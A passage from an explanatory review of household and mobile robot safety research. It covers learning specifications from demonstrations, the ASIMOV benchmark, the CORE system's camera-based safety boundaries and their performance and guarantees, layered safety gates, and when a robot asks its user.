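2. It merges points in the tree that have similar continuations. If one demonstration crosses two empty squares before charging and another crosses five, merging can produce a specification that allows any number.
3. It turns the counts into probabilities, which represent the demonstrator's preferences.

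The result is an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted events that accepts some sequences and rejects all others.

Merging makes the specification general, but too much merging loses requirements. If the software merges a point where the robot is wet with one where it is dry, the automaton no longer records the difference. A numerical setting controls how readily the software merges points. At 0.4, the automaton included the rule about drying, but at 4 it required only that the robot reach the charging station. Watanabe and colleagues describe choosing this setting as an open problem.

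Watanabe and colleagues solve this by using the safety formula. In this test, the formula forbids entering lava, and also charging after contact with water until the robot has visited the carpet or spent ten steps on empty squares. The software labels each point in the tree according to what the formula requires from there on, and merges two points only if their labels match, so "wet" and "dry" stay separate. They prove that the learned specification never accepts a sequence that violates the formula, as long as no demonstration does. With the formula, even a setting of 4 preserved the drying rule.

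However, the proof covers only the safety requirement that people had already thought of and written in the formula. The demonstrations supply the task and the preferences, but not this requirement.

Demonstrations can also teach accidental habits. Demonstrators who used the carpet always went to the charging station next, so the software learned that this was required. More varied demonstrations would correct the error, but the software cannot distinguish a habit from a requirement.

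It has the same difficulty with things that demonstrators never do. Suppose a carer shows a robot how to serve tea 20 times and always puts the cup in the middle of the table. The recordings would be the same whether the carer was keeping the cup away from a toddler or simply liked it there. If they do not include the cup's distance from the edge, the specification cannot include it either.

Learning a specification rather than movements lets a robot use what it learned in a different place. In simulation, an underwater robot learned to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, preferably the shipwreck first. When the researchers put the fish in its way, it visited the fish first and still completed the task.

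The software plans in changing surroundings by modeling them as an opponent in a game and searching for a strategy that succeeds whatever the opponent does. In one experiment, a robot arm mixed a cocktail while a person borrowed bottles. The strategy was guaranteed to succeed assuming that the person never interfered while the arm was holding a bottle, never borrowed the same bottle twice, and returned each one within two robot actions. A busy bartender could easily violate these domain assumptions.

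### Written constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

A *robot constitution* is a set of rules in ordinary language, such as "keep hot liquids out of children's reach". Makers can train a robot's model to follow the rules, or use another model to check each plan against them. In 2025, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues proposed generating such constitutions with software and introduced the ASIMOV benchmark for testing semantic safety.

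*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ASIMOV as generating dangerous scenarios from real scenes and hospital injury reports. Sinha and colleagues classify it as a question-answering benchmark, which means a model can be tested without moving a robot.

Injury reports could help robots infer missing requirements. In an invented example, a report describes a toddler who pulled a kettle off a counter by its cord, and a language model uses it to write the rule "keep the cords of hot appliances out of children's reach". The language model then uses another report, about an iron, to write a test question about whether the robot may leave a hot iron on the board with its cord hanging down. Testers compare the answers of the robot's model with and without the rule. The rules and the questions should come from different reports,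 because otherwise a good score might only mean that the rules fit the accidents they came from.

Injury reports are a promising source of missing requirements because they include accidents that no engineer imagined. But they describe accidents in homes without robots, so they will contain few cases of harm caused by robots, such as a robot blocking doors that an emergency team needs. They also leave out harm that does not send anyone to hospital.

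Sinha and colleagues point out that even when a robot's model produces a sensible plan, the robot's movements can contradict it. For example, a model may correctly answer that soft toys do not belong on hot stoves, yet the robot may not notice that the stove is on while holding a toy.

### CORE: from camera images to boundaries

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, which infers constraints while the robot is moving. It is designed for mobile robots that have neither a map nor a list of local hazards. It uses camera images with distance measurements, the robot's estimate of its own movement, and general written guidelines.

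A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, first lists the objects that matter for safety. It then describes safe and unsafe regions with four operators:

| Operator | Region | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ON | A surface | The floor is safe to drive on |
| NEAR | The object itself | A table is an obstacle |
| AROUND | The object and a margin around it | The area around a wet-floor sign is unsafe |
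| BETWEEN | The space between objects | A gap in a line of cones is closed |

Another model finds the pixels that belong to each object. The software subtracts the unsafe regions from the safe ones and uses the distance measurements to project the result onto a grid of 20-centimetre squares. A square counts as safe if at least half of its measured points are safe.

The controller then changes the robot's intended movement as little as possible while keeping it inside the safe area. If *h* is the distance to the nearest boundary in metres, it enforces

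speed towards the boundary ≤ 0.25 × *h* metres per second

The robot may approach the boundary at up to 25 centimetres per second when it is one metre away, and at up to 5 centimetres per second when it is 20 centimetres away. The limit falls to zero at the boundary, so the robot does not cross it. Engineers call *h* a *control barrier function*. The method enforces the boundary even if the boundary is in the wrong place.

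### How CORE performed

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In six tasks, the robot's ordinary controller steered it towards a danger, such as a wet-floor sign or an area closed off by cones. In six others, the planned route was safe and CORE was supposed to let the robot continue. The researchers ran each task five times.

| Source of the constraints | Dangerous tasks handled safely | Safe tasks completed |
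|---|---|---|
| People who supplied the correct constraints | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| CORE, from camera images | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| A language model, before the robot set off | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| None, only obstacle avoidance | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The third row is also relevant to constitutions. Rules written without seeing the surroundings, such as "avoid hazard indicators", helped only in obvious cases. A constitution based on injury reports might contain better rules, but the robot would still need to recognise where each rule applies.

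On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE correctly handled 13 of 15 dangerous runs and 13 of 15 safe ones. In one of the four failures, the vision-language model was too cautious and blocked a safe route. In the other three, the software put a constraint in the wrong place or misidentified an object.

These are good results for a robot that received no list of local hazards. But the researchers who wrote the tests also instructed the model to look for hazard indicators, people who need space, barriers and suitable surfaces, and the dangerous tasks fall into the same categories. The experiments show that CORE can recognise these types of danger in new scenes, but not that it can discover a different type. CORE's operators describe places to drive, so they cannot express the rule about the soft toy, which depends on what the robot is holding.

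In one failure directly relevant to the hospital delivery robot, the model listed the floor, a bin and a table in a simulated hospital and concluded that there were no hazards, although a wet-floor sign was visible in the image. CORE therefore treated the floor as safe. The model recognised the sign in the other four runs of this task.

When CORE recognises a wet-floor sign, it must also decide how much floor to avoid. It widens the sign's outline by a fixed number of pixels, so a sign six metres away gets a margin twice as wide in metres as one three metres away. The margin doesn't depend on how far the water has spread.

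The choice of model also affects accuracy and speed. On 100 test images, Gemma 3 27B, which CORE used, correctly identified 85 per cent of unsafe regions and took 4.1 seconds per image. A smaller version took 2.2 seconds but identified only 67 per cent. Newer models would probably be more accurate, but a mobile robot also needs the answer before it reaches the danger.

### What the guarantees cover

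Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that the robot will complete at least 90 per cent of its trips without entering an unsafe region. They start from the 85 per cent in the image test and lower it to 75 per cent to be cautious. At a maximum speed of 0.35 metres per second and about three seconds per image, the robot gets three looks at a danger while it travels four metres. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the danger every time is

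0.25³ ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 per cent. The full calculation also counts late detections and stays within the 10 per cent limit.

However, the misses may have a common cause, as with the hospital robot's five camera frames. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that assuming the same detection rate in every context is "not conservative". If the model always failed in a quarter of contexts and always succeeded in the rest, the guarantee would fall to 75 per cent. The main text says that a third of the permitted risk is reserved for contexts where detection fails, but the calculation in the appendix does not include this reserve.

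The calculation also uses only the vision-language model's error rate, but on the real robot, most failures came from a later step, when the software locates objects and places the boundaries.

In all 90 runs, simulated and real, CORE's controller never failed to enforce a boundary. All seven failures came from constraints that were wrong, missing or misplaced. In Zave and Jackson's terms, a control barrier function can help show that the robot meets its specification, S, but S may still be the wrong specification for the requirements, R. The proof by Watanabe and colleagues has the same limit.

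### Layered safeguards

Kim and colleagues recommend two separate checks between the robot's models and its motors. A *decision gate* checks each plan and can reject it or have the robot ask the user about it. An *action gate* checks each movement command and can change or block it. The decision gate should reject a plan to put the toy on the stove, because the action gate would allow the movements involved. If someone steps into the arm's path, the action gate has to respond because the decision gate may be too slow.

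The gates have to work together. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. If the decision gate forbids hot objects near children, it will reject the plan and leave the robot standing with the pan. The rule could instead require a larger minimum distance, perhaps 1 metre rather than the 0.3 metres for ordinary collisions. The action gate could then slow the robot down and steer it around the child to a place where it can put the pan down.

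An emergency stop also has to suit the load. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. Because the gentler stop takes longer, it is better for a person nearby only if the robot starts it early enough.

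Layers provide much less protection if they fail together. Kim and colleagues want the gates to share no parameters or training with the models they check, but they concede that large models from different companies may have learned from the same data. If a gate and the model it checks both learned that wet-floor signs are yellow, they may both miss a green one.

The position papers disagree about how much to rely on external checks. Kim and colleagues consider them necessary, because safety training alone leaves nothing to stop a model when it is wrong. Sinha and colleagues call such checks a final layer, and want makers to consider safety when they choose the data, model, training and hardware. For instance, a robot that can't smell will not notice that milk has gone off, however carefully another model checks its plan. Sinha and colleagues also warn that separate layers can together cause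 unsafe behaviour that none would cause alone.

Tsai and colleagues accept either design but want makers to test whether a particular protection lasts from the request to the physical outcome. CORE's results support such testing, because its controller passed every enforcement test and the robot still entered unsafe areas. These results are a reason not to treat an action gate's record as evidence that the whole robot is safe, though they are not a reason to leave the gate out.

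### Asking the user

A robot can also ask for information it lacks. Tsai and colleagues describe an owner who tells a robot to move a desk lamp. The lamp's cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table, so moving the lamp could pull the pitcher off the table even if the robot never touches the pitcher. If the robot cannot see whether the cord goes through the handle, it should look from another angle or ask before it moves the lamp.

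The difficulty is deciding when to ask. Kim and colleagues suggest *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for turning a model's scores into a shortlist. The robot's makers collect requests with known answers and choose a cutoff that the right answer's score exceeds 95 per cent of the time. When the owner asks for "my tablets" and there are two boxes in the cupboard, the robot shortlists every box that scores above the cutoff. If there is more than one on the shortlist, it asks the owner which to bring. The shortlist will include the right box about 95 per cent of the time, as long as requests in the home resemble those the makers collected.

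This method works for ambiguity the robot has recognised. It could lead the robot to ask *which* lamp to move, but not whether the cord is caught, unless the robot's description of the scene already includes the cord. Sinha and colleagues also doubt that uncertainty alone will reveal every dangerous situation, and warn that too many requests for help can overwhelm people.

The robot also has to determine who has the authority to answer. In another example from Tsai and colleagues, a homeowner forbids the robot to enter a room, and a guest later asks it to fetch something from that room. The guest may give the robot tasks but should not be able to cancel the restriction. Most models that turn images and instructions into movements receive only one instruction and do not generally distinguish the authority to assign tasks from the authority to change restrictions. Tsai and colleagues therefore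 propose separate inputs for the task and the safety requirement, with an outside check on who may change the safety requirement.

### Recognising an incomplete description

Tsai and colleagues want robots to treat an unresolved fact as unknown rather than safe. CORE did the opposite with the missed sign, because it treated the floor as safe unless the model reported a hazard. A more cautious system could require evidence that the floor is dry, but the robot would then stop more often on dry floors that reflect light.

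No robot can check everything about a room before it moves. Tsai and colleagues would limit the checks to facts that could change which action is safe. For the lamp, these include the path of its cord but not the colour of its shade. This makes the task manageable, but the robot still has to work out that cords can affect safety.

The robot may get a second chance to infer a missing requirement once it starts to act. Quartey's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, develops a three-dimensional scene model that updates as objects move, and robot skills that predict their own effects. With such predictions, a robot could lift the lamp by a centimetre and check whether anything else moved. If the pitcher moved too, the robot would detect that its description had left out a connection between them. This could save the pitcher, provided the first small movement did not tip it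 over.

Other missing requirements depend on things the robot cannot see. A hot glass can look like a cold one, so the robot would need a temperature sensor to avoid handing someone a hot glass. A folded cloth may have wet paint on the inside. Tsai and colleagues propose that the robot remember a restriction such as "do not wipe furniture with this cloth" until there is evidence that the cloth is clean, even if the owner has interrupted the washing and given the robot another task.

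Better perception and memory would help with these problems, but even highly capable robots would need separate work on safety. A robot that reaches the limit of its abilities still has to end the task safely, for example by putting down a hot drink that it cannot deliver. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) finds that current demonstrations offer no general guarantee of recovery from unanticipated failures.

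Tsai and colleagues suggest testing for omissions with pairs of scenes. The request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same, and only the path of the cord changes. A robot that moves the lamp in the same way in both scenes has missed the cord or ignored it, and one that refuses in both is too cautious. The test is easy to run and to repeat with other objects, but it can only reveal omissions that the testers have already thought of.
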